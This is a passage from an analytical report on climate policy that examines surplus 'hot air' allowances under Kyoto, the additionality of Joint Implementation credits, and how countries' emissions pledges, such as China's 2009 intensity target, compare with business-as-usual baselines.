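Paltsev describes a 1999 European Union proposal that would have limited each country's net sales of allowances to about 5% of its five-year budget. Under that limit, Russia could have sold around 160 MtC of its 877 MtC in Victor and colleagues' central scenario. It could have sold more only by verifying that it had cut emissions through its own action since 1993. The proposal would have required someone to determine how much every large seller would have cut emissions without the Protocol, which Paltsev pointed out is much harder than measuring a country's emissions.

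The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia, Russia, Ukraine and several other countries opposed the limit because free trade in allowances would make the targets cheaper to meet. In Paltsev's economic model, which supported their position, the limit imposed substantial costs without reducing total emissions much. Although the EU side backed the limit, *Hot Air Trading under the Kyoto Protocol* (Woerdman 2005) reports that 40% of the officials interviewed from EU member states personally disagreed with it. Officials' main reason for the limit was concern that rich countries would buy allowances instead of cutting emissions at home, and hot air was their second.

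Environmental groups objected on grounds of "environmental integrity", the principle that a trade should not raise total emissions. Suppose two countries have 100 allowances each, and one emits 70 tonnes while the other would like to emit 120. Without trade, the second country must cut 20 tonnes, and the two emit 170 tonnes in total. If it buys 20 of the first country's spare allowances, they emit 190. Both totals are below the combined limit of 200, but the sale has added 20 tonnes to the atmosphere.

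Woerdman argued that the sale is harmless in a "formal" sense, because the countries still respect the limit they agreed on. He considered it harmful only in an "ethical" sense, if governments are expected to forgo a legal and profitable trade because it leaves emissions higher than they would otherwise be. The distinction is sound, but calling the harm "ethical" is misleading, because the extra 20 tonnes physically warm the climate.

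His other argument is stronger. The example takes the limit of 200 as given, but negotiators chose the limits knowing that countries could trade. The United States was at first willing only to stabilise its emissions, and it accepted a cut because it expected to buy cheap allowances from Russia and Ukraine, which in turn accepted targets because they expected to sell them. Woerdman cites an economic model in which blocking the surplus would have led the United States to demand a weaker target, possibly by more than the amount of the surplus. If so, tighter targets elsewhere offset the extra emissions that the hot air allowed.

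The United States withdrew from the Protocol in March 2001, abandoning the target that the surplus was supposed to have secured, while Russia and Ukraine kept their allowances. The surplus may still have helped to bring the Protocol into force. That required ratification by industrialised countries responsible for 55% of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, which was impossible without Russia once the United States had left. Russia ratified in 2004, though Morel and Shishlov suggest that EU support for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization was part of the deal. The EU meanwhile gave up its proposal, partly to stop Canada and Japan from leaving as well. According to Woerdman, many European officials came to see the sale of hot air as unavoidable.

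Korppoo and Spencer describe a widespread sense in Russia that the country had earned its surplus allowances through the hardship of the 1990s. In June 2009, the head of the Russian delegation told other negotiators that the fall in Russian emissions had to a significant extent made up for the growth of emissions elsewhere. That is a fair description of the effect on the atmosphere, but it is an awkward argument for selling the surplus because, as Korppoo and Spencer point out, the benefit disappears once another country uses the allowances to emit more. Russia could claim credit for the tonnes it had not emitted or sell the right to emit them, but doing both would count them twice.

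### Attempts to make the sales green

Some governments looked for a compromise in green investment schemes, in which the seller promises to spend the proceeds on reducing emissions. Aldrich and Koerner distinguish "hard" schemes, which pay for projects with measurable results, from "soft" ones. Hard schemes sometimes aim to save one tonne for every allowance sold. Estonia, for instance, supported better district heating networks and more efficient factories. A soft scheme puts the money into a general fund for measures such as loan guarantees or consumer incentives, and nobody can say exactly how many tonnes these save.

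The Protocol did not require either kind and had no rules for them, so buyers and sellers decided for themselves what counted. Poland, Slovakia and Lithuania sold allowances before they had finished setting up their schemes. Hungary said it might use the money to relieve a budget crisis, then changed its mind. Slovakia sold 15 million allowances to a new company called Interblue for €5.05 each, and Interblue resold them for €8 or more, a gain of at least €44 million. Japan insisted on green schemes and became a major customer, buying 226 million allowances by the end of 2013, many of them from the Czech Republic, Ukraine and Estonia. But the public transaction log recorded only transfers between countries, so outsiders could not check which scheme, if any, a purchase had funded.

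Korppoo and Spencer identify a problem with even an honest scheme. If Ukraine sells an allowance and uses the money to cut its own emissions by a tonne, it is left with another spare allowance. The scheme offsets the first sale only if Ukraine never sells the second allowance.

### Joint Implementation and the missing safeguard

Russia sold none of its allowances directly in the early years. Korppoo and Spencer suggest several reasons, including plentiful oil and gas revenue, legal obstacles to transferring state assets, and a lack of willing buyers. Russia found another outlet for its surplus in Joint Implementation (JI), a Kyoto scheme under which a project that cuts emissions in one industrialised country earns credits for use in another. These credits were easier to sell because companies in the EU's emissions trading system could use them to cover their emissions, which they could not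 do with Kyoto allowances.

In theory, Joint Implementation (JI) could not increase total emissions, because a host country had to cancel one allowance for each credit it issued. Suppose a factory earns 100 credits for a cut it would have made anyway. The buyer may now emit 100 tonnes more, but the host has lost 100 allowances. If the host has no surplus, it must make a real cut elsewhere to stay within its budget, so it has a reason to reject weak projects. A large surplus removes that reason, because the host can cancel allowances it was never going to use.

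Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, a study for the Stockholm Environment Institute, reported that countries had issued almost 872 million JI credits by March 2015, about 95% of them from countries with a significant surplus. They examined whether each of 60 sampled projects was "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the credits. They looked at when work began, whether the project was profitable anyway, and whether similar projects were already common. The claim of additionality was implausible for projects that had earned 73% of the sample's credits, and questionable for another 12%. They concluded that JI may have allowed global emissions to be about 600 Mt higher than if countries had met their targets at home.

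The largest group of projects, with 26% of all credits, aimed to prevent fires in Ukrainian coal waste heaps, mostly by extracting the remaining coal. Almost all had started at least four years before they were registered. Their combined paperwork implied that they had produced around 30% of Ukraine's coal, which Kollmuss and colleagues considered highly unrealistic. In Russia, a group of projects earned credits for using gas that oil fields would otherwise have burned off. Their baselines implied that without the projects, emissions from this practice would have risen well above any level since 1990.

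The researchers acknowledge that these verdicts are judgments based on public documents, and another team might classify some projects differently. The comparison between countries is more persuasive than any single verdict. Kollmuss and colleagues had serious doubts about more than 80% of the credits from Russia and Ukraine, but rated 97% of Germany's highly. Morel and Shishlov found a similar contrast among projects that remove nitrous oxide at nitric acid plants. Ukraine, which had surplus allowances, used the most lenient baseline available, while France, whose emissions budget was tight, used a much stricter one.

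Poland also had a large surplus, yet Kollmuss and colleagues rated 70% of its credits highly. A surplus removes a government's incentive to check projects, but it doesn't force the government to approve bad ones, and the kind of project also matters. Outside supervision might have made up for the missing incentive, but host countries issued 97% of JI credits under a procedure that let them approve projects themselves.

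### The price falls and the surplus remains

Buyers never needed most of the allowances and credits on offer. Korppoo and Spencer cite estimates of demand for 2008–2012 of 1.6 Gt, almost all from the EU and Japan, against a potential supply of 9–12 Gt of surplus allowances and project credits. In late 2008, Slovakia's allowances sold for about €5 a tonne and some of Poland's for €10. Morel and Shishlov put the average market price of project credits at around $0.10 a tonne by 2014. Eastern European countries probably earned a few billion euros in total from exporting allowances and credits, far below the $22 billion at the bottom of Victor and colleagues' range for Russia and Ukraine alone.

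Canada's withdrawal in 2011 shows how misleading the earlier price expectations had become. The government said that staying in the Kyoto Protocol would cost $14 billion. Morel and Shishlov calculated that Canada was short of 728 million units, which at $0.10 each would have cost $70–80 million. Canadian purchases would have raised the price, but probably not by much, since there would still have been more units than buyers needed.

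If governments can trade allowances freely, a price near zero suggests that their targets, taken together, require almost nothing beyond what they were already doing. This inference does not require an estimate of what emissions would have been without the targets. Kyoto's prices are weaker evidence, because many buyers avoided surplus allowances to protect their reputations, and the price of credits fell partly because European companies had already bought as many as they could use.

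The unsold allowances threatened to weaken the next agreement. Den Elzen and colleagues modelled the more ambitious pledges that industrialised countries had made for 2020, which on paper amounted to a cut of 19% from the 1990 level. If countries could carry over and trade all their surpluses, the actual cut would be 13% and the carbon price would be $5 a tonne. If all surpluses were cancelled, including the new ones that weak 2020 pledges would create, the cut would be 21% and the price $24.

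In this model, Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would earn $11 billion in 2020 with the surplus and $12 billion without it. Cancelling the surplus would leave them far fewer units to sell, but each would sell for almost five times as much. They would earn the most, $19 billion, by giving up the Kyoto surplus and selling only the new one. Russia nonetheless defended its allowances, and its first offer for 2020 would have created many more. In June 2009, its president proposed a target of 10–15% below the 1990 level, although emissions were already more than 30% below that level.

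### The Doha limits

At Doha in December 2012, governments reached a compromise on the rules for a second commitment period from 2013 to 2020. According to Carbon Market Watch, the EU settled its own position only on the tenth day of the two-week conference, because Poland opposed any limit. The final decision let countries carry over their whole surplus but restricted its use. A country with a new target could use its own old allowances freely, but could buy surplus allowances from other countries only up to 2% of its original allocation. A country without a new target, such as Russia, could not sell its surplus to countries that had one. The EU, Japan, Australia, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein and Monaco also declared that they would not use other countries' surpluses.

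A separate rule limited new hot air by capping a country's allowances for the eight years at eight times its average annual emissions in 2008–2010 and cancelling any excess. Ukraine stood to lose many allowances because it had offered a target of 20% below the 1990 level, although its emissions had fallen by as much as 60%. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to withdraw.

This rule replaced a base year two decades old with recent emissions. It is easy to apply and hard to manipulate because it needs no forecast. But it is a rough baseline, because it gives a country with a recovering economy no room for its emissions to grow, and a country whose emissions are already falling can still end up with a surplus. The amendment containing these rules came into force only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. The decision also did not settle what would happen to the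 old allowances after that period.

### Slack targets under the Paris Agreement

Australia wanted to use its old Kyoto allowances to meet its Paris target. Carbon Market Watch's *Empty targets?* (2019) reports that most experts and governments instead regarded these allowances as an accounting device with no value outside the Protocol. Countries still held 14.1 billion of them at the time.

Australia's surplus came from its lenient target and the accounting rules for land use, not from economic collapse. Morel and Shishlov explain that one rule let countries where land use was a net source of emissions in 1990 add those emissions to their base year. This raised Australia's base-year total by 31.6%, and its target already allowed an 8% increase. Without the rules on land use and forests, the country would have missed that target. In December 2020, the Australian government gave up its plan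 to use the surplus toward its 2030 target, saying it expected to meet the target without it.

Old allowances are the smaller part of the problem, because a slack NDC can create new hot air. Article 6 of the Paris Agreement lets one country sell emission reductions to another, which counts them towards its own NDC. To prevent both countries from claiming the same cut, the rules that governments adopted in Glasgow in 2021 require the seller to add the tonnes it sells to its own emissions when it reports on its target. This adjustment works like the cancelled allowance under JI and fails in the same circumstances.

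The hypothetical country from earlier in the report pledged to emit no more than 144 Mt, and an independent institute expected it to emit 140 Mt with no new policy. If the institute is right, the country can sell 4 Mt of allowances without cutting its emissions. Its adjusted emissions are then 144 Mt, exactly on target. The buyer emits 4 Mt more than it otherwise could, which raises the world's emissions by 4 Mt even though both governments have followed the rules.

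Kollmuss and colleagues warned of this in 2015, before the Paris Agreement existed. They added that a recession or a cheap new technology might make a target easy to meet even if it looked demanding when the government adopted it. They also saw a risk in single-year targets, because a country with a target only for 2030 could sell doubtful reductions from 2026 without making that target harder to meet. They therefore recommended allowing sales only by countries that convert their targets into multi-year budgets.

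In 2019, Carbon Market Watch proposed a more direct remedy, which was to bar countries whose targets are above BAU from selling the difference or carrying it over to their next NDC. To enforce such a ban, someone would have to decide which BAU projection is correct, and that choice greatly affects how much hot air is counted. Using the lowest estimate of each country's target and the highest estimate of its BAU emissions, the group found 18.7 Gt of hot air for 2021–2030 across 50 countries. Using the highest target estimates and the lowest BAU estimates, it found 28.3 Gt across 73 countries.

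## Projections: comparing pledges with the emissions expected anyway

To compare a pledge with a projection, an analyst converts the pledge into tonnes for the target year and subtracts that figure from the emissions projected for the same year without the pledge. A positive result estimates how large a cut the pledge requires, while a negative one means that the target is slack. Uncertainty about how many tonnes pledges allow and what countries would emit anyway also explains Carbon Market Watch's wide range for hot air.

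The projection usually comes from a model of the energy system. The modeller makes assumptions about how fast population and economic output will grow, what each technology will cost and which policies will be in force. Two modellers who differ only in their assumptions about policies can reach opposite conclusions about whether the same pledge is ambitious.

### Which policies to include

Suppose two countries would each emit 100 Mt in 2035 with no climate policy. The first passes a carbon tax in 2024 that will reduce its 2035 emissions to 80 Mt. In 2026, both countries pledge to emit no more than 80 Mt in 2035, and the second, which had no climate policy until then, passes the same tax. Measured against a no-policy baseline from 2023, each pledge is a 20 Mt cut. Measured against current-policies projections made just before the pledges, the second country's pledge is a 20 Mt cut and the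 first country's is no cut, even though both countries end up with the same tax and emissions.

The current-policies baseline correctly shows that the first country's pledge added nothing to its tax. But judging that country's government by this result is unfair, because the government acted two years before its neighbour. A current-policies baseline also gives governments a reason to delay new policies until they have made a pledge. A no-policy baseline removes that incentive, but it lets a government claim credit for the same tax in one pledge after another. As the cut-off date recedes, it also gets harder to estimate what the country would have emitted without any of the policies passed since.

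Depth, as defined earlier, is the departure from what would have happened without the pledge, so the current-policies projection is usually the better baseline. But if the first government passed its tax because it knew that negotiations were coming, some of the 20 Mt is an effect of the agreement, just as some of the early cuts in CFCs may have been an effect of the Montreal Protocol.

*The emissions gap and its implications* (den Elzen, Höhne and colleagues, 2017) compared the unconditional NDCs with both kinds of baseline. It projected global emissions in 2030 of 64.7 Gt with no new climate policies after 2005, and 58.9 Gt under the policies governments had adopted by 2017. The NDCs amounted to a cut of 9 Gt from the first level and 4 Gt from the second, so more than half of the larger cut came from policies already in place. The researchers expected the no-policy baseline to become less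 and less useful.

### China's pledge of 2009

In November 2009, shortly before the Copenhagen climate conference, China said it would cut its carbon intensity (carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output) by 40–45% between 2005 and 2020. The European Union had asked large developing countries to keep their emissions 15–30% below BAU. The argument over whether China's pledge amounted to such a reduction became the best-documented dispute about a BAU baseline in climate policy.

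Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thought China's pledge to cut its carbon intensity required little beyond what was expected anyway. In *Assessing China's Carbon-Cutting Proposal*, he used projections that already included China's existing policies. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expected carbon intensity to fall by 46% with no further action, the International Energy Agency (IEA) by 40%, and a Chinese government institute by 44%. Only a study from Renmin University in Beijing, which projected a 33% fall, implied that the pledge would require much further action. The study assumed slower economic growth, and therefore fewer new, efficient factories and a slower shift from heavy industry to services.

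Levi called China's recent policies important and said that the projections had improved partly because of them. The EIA had expected a fall of 39% in its 2008 edition and 46% a year later. The pledge would have required a small cut relative to the 2008 projection, but the policies China added in the meantime had helped lower expected emissions to the point where the pledge no longer appeared to require any.

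Critics of this reasoning said that it confused a forecast with business as usual. Chandler and Wang (2009), in *Memo to Copenhagen*, called the commitment significant and complained that the doubters were giving political cover to American opponents of climate action. *A Clear-Eyed Look at China's Climate Target*, from the American environmental group NRDC, argued that a "reference scenario" that includes many recent policies is not business as usual. It noted that five years earlier, the EIA had expected China's emissions to grow by 0.7% for every 1% of economic growth.

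Levi wrote that nobody seemed to have modelled China's emissions with only the policies of about 2005, but that older forecast helps to estimate them. In 2009, the EIA expected Chinese output to grow by 218% between 2005 and 2020. If emissions had grown by 0.7% for each 1% of output growth, they would have risen by about 125%, and carbon intensity would have fallen by about 29%. The pledge would then have required emissions 15–22% below the baseline, roughly the lower half of what the EU had requested. This estimate is rough because it combines an old ratio with a newer growth forecast, but it suggests that much of the disagreement was about the cut-off date.

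### Same projection, different answers

Zhang (2011), in *Breaking the Impasse in International Climate Negotiations*, accepted the IEA's 2009 projection, which Levi had also used, with all the recent policies it included. The IEA expected China to emit 9.6 Gt of carbon dioxide in 2020. Zhang calculated that China's pledge would reduce this by 0.46–1.2 Gt, or 4.8–12.7%, and concluded that even the smaller cut went beyond business as usual.

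Zhang's percentages imply that the IEA expected carbon intensity to fall by about 37%. Levi had calculated 40%, and the economists Carlo Carraro and Massimo Tavoni, writing for VoxEU in January 2010, put the same projection at roughly 45%. All three readings include the same policies, so they probably differ because the analysts used different figures for output or for emissions in 2005. The difference is large enough to change whether the pledge required more than the IEA already expected.

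Carraro and Tavoni also tried a simpler method. Over the previous 20 years, each 1% rise in Chinese income per person had gone with a fall of about 0.5% in carbon intensity. If that continued, intensity would fall by 41% by 2020 and the pledge would need almost no effort. But since 2004 the fall had been only 0.3% for each 1% rise in income, and at that rate intensity would fall by 27%. At South Korea's rate of 0.25%, it would fall by 23%. In these two cases, they reported, China would need to reduce its emissions by 26% and 33% to reach the middle of its target range. Those percentages match the tonnages they gave only if the reductions are divided by the target level of emissions. Divided by the baseline, the reductions are about 21% and 25%.

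In *How Ambitious are China and India's Emissions Intensity Targets?*, Stern and Jotzo (2010) built a baseline from data on 85 countries from 1971 to 2007. They estimated how much of each country's energy use per unit of output could be explained by its capital, workforce, fuels, industries and winter temperatures, and treated the rest as its underlying energy efficiency. China had been catching up with the United States, but more slowly than in the late 1990s. They assumed that China would keep closing the gap at its latest rate, about 2.5% a year, while American efficiency continued to improve at 2.3% a year. Under these assumptions, China's carbon intensity falls by only 24%.

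Stern and Jotzo also estimated that carbon intensity would fall by 33% if efficiency improved at its average rate for 2000–2007, and by 38% at its average rate for 1971–2007, both short of the pledge. To reach the target through efficiency alone, China would have to make nearly all its new investment about as efficient as the average American plant. They therefore called the target ambitious. In contrast, their results suggested that India could meet its pledge of a 20–25% cut with little or no climate policy.

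These results are easier to compare as cuts in emissions. Let b be the fall in intensity expected without the pledge and p the promised fall. If output is the same in both cases, then

required cut = 1 − (1 − p) / (1 − b)

With a baseline fall of 24% and a promised fall of 40%, emissions must be 1 − 0.60/0.76, or 21%, below the baseline.

| Baseline | Expected fall in intensity, 2005–2020 | Where the 40–45% pledge puts emissions |
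|---|---|---|
| EIA 2009, in Levi | 46% | 11% to 2% above baseline |
| Chinese government institute, in Levi | 44% | 7% above to 2% below |
| Long-run trend, in Carraro and Tavoni | 41% | 2% above to 7% below |
| IEA 2009, in Levi | 40% | 0% to 8% below |
| EIA 2008, in Levi | 39% | 2% to 10% below |
| IEA 2009, implied by Zhang | 37% | 5% to 13% below |
| Renmin University, in Levi | 33% | 10% to 18% below |
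| Trend since 2004, in Carraro and Tavoni | 27% | 18% to 25% below |
| Preferred scenario of Stern and Jotzo | 24% | 21% to 28% below |

So the pledge was either weaker than business as usual or about as deep as the EU had asked for. A larger set of models did not narrow the range. Tavoni (2010), in *Assessing the climate pledges of China and India*, examined the reference scenarios from a comparison of energy and climate models. The two countries' pledges required extra cuts in roughly half of these scenarios but not in the rest.

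Stern and Jotzo's baseline does not completely exclude the effects of recent policies, though it may seem the natural choice for doing so. Government policy contributed to China's past efficiency gains, and extending the trend carries that contribution into the baseline. They also took their fuel shares from an IEA scenario and warned that any clean-energy policies in it would make their baseline fall too steeply. Few of the individual effects in their statistical model were significant. Their 24% figure depends more on a considered guess about how fast China would catch up than on the data from the other 84 countries.

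Stern later compared his own estimate of a 15% fall in intensity for 2010–2020 with the models Tavoni had examined, which predicted an average fall of 27%. In *What is Business as Usual for China and India?* (2010), a post on his blog Stochastic Trend, he wrote that China might well achieve the 27%, but as a result of policy. He conceded that there was "a lot of uncertainty about what is BAU".

### Past effort as a yardstick

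Both sides also compared the pledge with what China was already doing. Its five-year plan for 2006–2010 aimed to cut energy use per unit of output by 20%. Levi calculated that this plan, together with its goals for clean energy, would reduce carbon intensity by about 24% in five years. The pledge would then require further cuts of only 11–15% in each of the next two five-year periods, so China seemed to be promising to reduce carbon intensity more slowly than it already was.

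Zhang used the same plan to argue the opposite, that a further cut would be harder than the last one. China had already closed 60 gigawatts of small, inefficient coal plants and could not do so again. In the second half of 2010, several provinces also tried to reach the goal by making thousands of factories shut for five days after every nine days of operation, but the country still missed its target.

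Zhang is right that a slower pace can take as much effort once the cheapest options have gone. Levi had anticipated this and replied that plenty of cheap options remained, including cutting a great deal of wasted energy. The factory closures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they show the cost of saving energy in a rush at the end of a plan rather than over ten years.

The pledge may also have had some value even if the central projections were correct. China's carbon intensity had fallen for years and then risen in the early 2000s, when cement, aluminium and other heavy industries expanded. A government that promises to match a projection is promising to prevent another such rise. Suppose intensity is equally likely to fall by 30%, 40% or 50% without a pledge. A promise of 40% requires no extra cut if intensity would have fallen by 40% or 50% anyway, but it requires a 14% cut in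 emissions if intensity would have fallen by only 30%. The average cut required across the three cases is almost 5%, even though the cut at the central estimate is zero.

Levi suggested asking China to commit to its policies instead of an intensity target. A government can control whether it keeps an efficiency standard, but it can't control carbon intensity, which also depends on economic growth, so it will tend to offer a cautious intensity target. China's existing goal of getting 15% of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2020 already went beyond the IEA's projection of 11.9%. Levi calculated that replacing coal to close this gap would cut emissions in 2020 by another 4%. He added this to the IEA's 40% to get a fall in intensity of 44%, but a 4% cut in 2020 emissions lowers intensity by only about 2% of its 2005 level, so the total should be about 42%. Stern and Jotzo also found that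 the clean-energy goal added about 2 percentage points to the fall in intensity.

### What the outcome settled

China reached its target early. According to *What to Expect in China's Second NDC* (2019), by the Chinese research group IGDP, carbon intensity in 2018 was 45.8% below the 2005 level. This is almost exactly what the EIA had projected for 2020, which seems to support Levi's view but does not prove it.

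The outcome is just as consistent with the view of Yang, Zhang and Wang, who estimated in *Forecasting China's Carbon Intensity* that intensity would fall by only 33% by 2020 under BAU, so China would need extra effort to keep its pledge. The actual fall of 45.8% put emissions about 19% below their baseline, but not below the EIA's. Nobody can tell from China's emissions which baseline was right. Even if there was a cut, it may have come from policies that the government wanted for other reasons, such as cleaner air or lower oil imports.

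The outcome was difficult to measure. Zhang recorded how official figures for energy intensity changed as statisticians revised the data on output and energy use. The first figures for 2006, 2007 and 2008 add up to a fall of 8.8%, and the final ones to a fall of 12.4%. A country can move closer to an intensity target when its statisticians revise their estimate of output upwards.

### The American target of 2002

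The United States faced this criticism before China did. In February 2002, the George W. Bush administration set a goal of cutting the greenhouse gas intensity of the American economy by 18% by 2012. Business groups called it a significant contribution. Critics, including the political scientist David Victor, pointed out that the country's carbon intensity had peaked in 1922 and had fallen by about 18% a decade since.

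An analyst can judge this target without an energy model by assuming that an 80-year trend will last another ten years. The trend covers only carbon, while the goal also covered other gases, but the two match closely enough that anyone who calls the target ambitious should have to prove it. The American goal would also have let emissions rise by 10% if the economy grew by 3% a year. The case against China's pledge was weaker because China's trend had recently reversed, so the answer depended on which years an analyst extended.

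### Forecasts from before Paris

*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* (Houser, Larsen and Greenstone, 2023) compares the Paris pledges with a projection made before they existed, the IEA's 2014 outlook, rather than an updated one. The IEA published the outlook on 12 November 2014, the day the United States and China jointly announced their targets, and assumed no reductions from the coming Paris conference. The baseline therefore excludes policies that governments later adopted to meet their pledges, which would have lowered it and made the pledges look less ambitious.

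The researchers began with 99 countries that produced 95% of global emissions, and could convert the first pledges of 77 into tonnes. The rest included Algeria and Saudi Arabia, which had promised cuts from baselines they did not state, and 13 countries that had only listed policies. Of the 77 pledges, 57 would bring emissions below the IEA baseline in 2030 and 20 would not. Together, the pledges came to a cut of 6.6 Gt, or 12%. The United States accounted for 1.35 Gt of this, other developed countries for 1.57 Gt and developing countries for 3.69 Gt.

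Many developing countries had stated their own BAU forecasts, but Houser and colleagues used these only to work out how many tonnes of emissions each pledge allowed. They then measured each cut from the IEA-based baseline, because a government can inflate its own forecast to make its pledged cut look deeper.

Their baseline also has weaknesses. The IEA made separate projections only for large economies, so the researchers applied regional growth rates to smaller countries. If a country's economy was likely to grow more slowly than its neighbours', its baseline was too high, and a weak target could count as one of the 57. The IEA also projected only carbon dioxide from energy, which is about 65% of global emissions. The researchers assumed that most other emissions would grow at the same rate, and they held land-use emissions constant.

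The second round of pledges, in 2020 and 2021, shows how much the date of the baseline matters. Compared with the 2014 projection, the updated pledges doubled the global cut in 2030 from 12% to 24%. But solar and wind power were much cheaper by 2021 than in 2014, and a baseline fixed before Paris counts the resulting fall in emissions as part of the pledged cut. Houser and colleagues therefore also used the IEA's 2019 outlook, which gave a cut of 8.0 Gt. The newer baseline accounts for cheaper technology, but it also includes policies that governments had adopted to keep their first pledges, so neither baseline isolates what the second round required.

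The paper mainly examines whether other countries respond to American action. It finds that in the first round they pledged 3.9 tonnes of cuts for every tonne the United States pledged. This ratio doesn't show that the American pledge caused the others. The researchers say their estimates are not causal, because they rest on a forecast.

### Pledges and current policies in 2026

The most recent comparison by country comes from PBL, the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency. Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026), in *The new NDCs for 2035*, set the new pledges of the large economies beside projections of their emissions under current policies. They call the difference the implementation gap, and it varies widely:

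| Target compared with current policies | Examples |
|---|---|
| Much lower emissions | Brazil |
| About the same | EU, Japan, South Africa |
| Higher emissions | China, India, Russia |

In 2017, den Elzen and colleagues expected Brazil, China, India and Russia to meet or nearly meet their 2030 targets with existing policies, while the EU, Japan and South Africa needed to do more. Brazil is no longer in the first group, but China, India and Russia have again pledged slack targets.

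A target equal to the emissions expected under current policies can still be ambitious, because the government may have adopted those policies to meet it. Comparing the two shows whether a country needs further policies to meet its target. Den Elzen and colleagues warned in 2017 that their own comparison did not indicate how ambitious a target was.

Hooijschuur and colleagues stress that these results are considerably uncertain because of the ranges around current-policies projections. For China and India, the emissions implied by the targets are also uncertain, because converting those targets into tonnes requires a forecast too.

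### Replacing slack targets

Slack targets also inflate the total when analysts add up the world's pledges. Like the Climate Action Tracker, PBL replaces a slack target with the country's projected emissions, so the hypothetical country from earlier would count as 140 Mt, not 144 Mt. On this basis, the unconditional NDCs lead to global emissions of 51–51.5 Gt in 2035, which is 8–9% below the 2019 level and 3–4 Gt below the level projected under current policies.

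Hooijschuur and colleagues state in a footnote that using the targets as written would raise their estimate of global emissions by 6.0–6.8 Gt, to about 57–58 Gt. That is 2–4% above the 2019 level and also more than current policies are projected to produce.

Using the lower number makes sense for a forecast because a target is a ceiling. A government heading for 140 Mt doesn't have to burn more coal to reach a target of 144 Mt. The convention also works for measuring depth, since a slack target requires neither a cut nor an increase. But it assumes that current policies will last and that nobody will use the slack. If governments sold the slack under Article 6, the buyers could emit some of the missing 6 Gt.

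The convention can also make projection errors look like emissions cuts. Suppose ten countries each have a target of 100 Mt and would emit exactly that under current policies, so their pledges require no cuts. An analyst's projections are 10 Mt too high for five of them and 10 Mt too low for the other five. The errors cancel in the projected total, which is correct at 1,000 Mt. But taking the lower of target and projection for each country gives 100 Mt for the first five and 90 Mt for the rest, or 950 Mt in total. The pledges now seem to cut emissions by 50 Mt. Such errors may account for some of PBL's gap of 3–4 Gt, but they are less likely to explain a gap as large as Brazil's.

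The total with the convention is a reasonable estimate of future emissions if governments keep both their pledges and their policies, while the total without it is the amount the pledges permit. Someone who reads only that the NDCs imply a cut of 8–9% will probably mistake that figure for what governments have promised.

### Several measures at once

The economists Joseph Aldy and William Pizer argue that analysts should compare countries on several measures together, because no single measure captures effort well, is easy to observe and also works for every country. Their measures include the cut from base-year emissions, the cut from business-as-usual emissions, the carbon price that a pledge implies and the pledge's total cost.

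The American and Chinese pledges at Copenhagen show how much the choice matters. The United States proposed to emit 17% less in 2020 than in 2005. According to Levi, China's pledge would let its emissions rise by 75–91% over the same period if its economy grew as the EIA expected. By that measure, there is no comparison between them. But an absolute target can be converted into an intensity target with the formula that Stern and Jotzo used:

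1 − I = (1 − E) / (1 + G)

Here E is the cut in emissions, G is economic growth over the whole period and I is the resulting cut in intensity. If the American economy grew by 44% in 15 years, a 17% cut in emissions would cut intensity by about 42%, in the middle of China's range. Levi found that, counting only from 2010, the United States would have to cut its intensity by 35% and China by 21–28%.

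Stern and Jotzo prefer intensity for this comparison because it removes the advantage that slow growth gives rich countries. They admit that equal cuts in intensity may not take equal effort. A country that is already efficient has fewer cheap improvements left, and a slow-growing economy builds less new equipment each year, so it may have to scrap old plants early.

Comparing prices and costs addresses this more directly. Suppose two countries must each cut 10 Mt from BAU. In the first, a carbon price of $5 a tonne is enough, while the second has already closed its worst plants and needs $60. If the cost of each further tonne rises steadily from zero, the total cost is half the price multiplied by the tonnes, or $25 million in the first country and $300 million in the second. The second country's cuts cost more, but if its national income is $3 trillion and the first's is $50 billion, they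 take only 0.01% of its income, compared with 0.05% for the first.

Most of these measures still depend on the baseline. If the first country's BAU forecast is 10 Mt too high, the country doesn't have to cut anything, and the price and the cost also fall to zero, but its pledged cut from the base year stays the same.

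## Checks on the baselines themselves

Comparing a pledge with a projection is useful only if the projection is sound, and many pledges rely on the government's own. Analysts can compare these official baselines with independent projections for the same year. They can also check how far off old forecasts were.

### What a government gains from a high baseline

If a target is a percentage below BAU, the forecast decides how many tonnes the country may emit. Suppose a government promises a cut of r from a baseline of B, but emissions without the pledge would really be T. Then

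real cut = 1 − (1 − r) × B / T

The hypothetical country from earlier promises to emit 20% less than a BAU of 180 Mt, or 144 Mt. If emissions would really have reached 180 Mt, the real cut is 20%. If they would have reached 160 Mt, it is 10%, and at 144 Mt it is zero. The more a baseline exceeds the true figure, the larger the cut that a government can promise for free:

| Baseline is too high by | Largest promised cut that requires nothing |
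|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

A government with a high baseline can announce a larger percentage cut without adopting a more expensive policy. It may also be able to sell the apparent surplus under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, or ask for foreign money to prevent emissions that would never have happened. It is unlikely to be caught, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the policy.

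None of this proves that any particular government deliberately inflated its baseline, because officials who sincerely expect a boom will publish the same high number as officials who want an easy target.

### An independent yardstick for 173 countries

Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, in *A unified modelling framework for projecting sectoral greenhouse gas emissions*, built a set of projections that owes nothing to governments' own forecasts. It runs to 2050 and covers five sectors in 173 countries, which produced 99% of the world's emissions in 2018, leaving out land use and forests. For each sector, the two economists split emissions into three factors:

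sector emissions = (sector emissions / output) × (output / population) × population

Suppose a country's power stations emit 100 Mt. If population grows by 10%, output per person grows by 40% and emissions per unit of output fall by 25%, the power stations will emit 100 × 1.1 × 1.4 × 0.75, or about 116 Mt.

Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma took future population and income from a "middle of the road" scenario widely used in climate research, and adjusted the first few years with International Monetary Fund forecasts. They estimated how emissions per unit of output would change based on each country's record up to 2018. Where that record was short or erratic, the model relied more on the pattern in other countries. The procedure is the same for all 173 countries, so a government's growth plan cannot raise its country's baseline.

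They compared total emissions with the official baselines of only three countries, Indonesia, Iran and Turkey. Each official figure for 2030 was more than 50% above the model's median projection. If a baseline is 50% too high, a pledge to cut emissions by up to a third from that baseline requires no real reduction. The economists concluded that all three countries might do better than their unconditional pledges without substantial changes in policy or technology.

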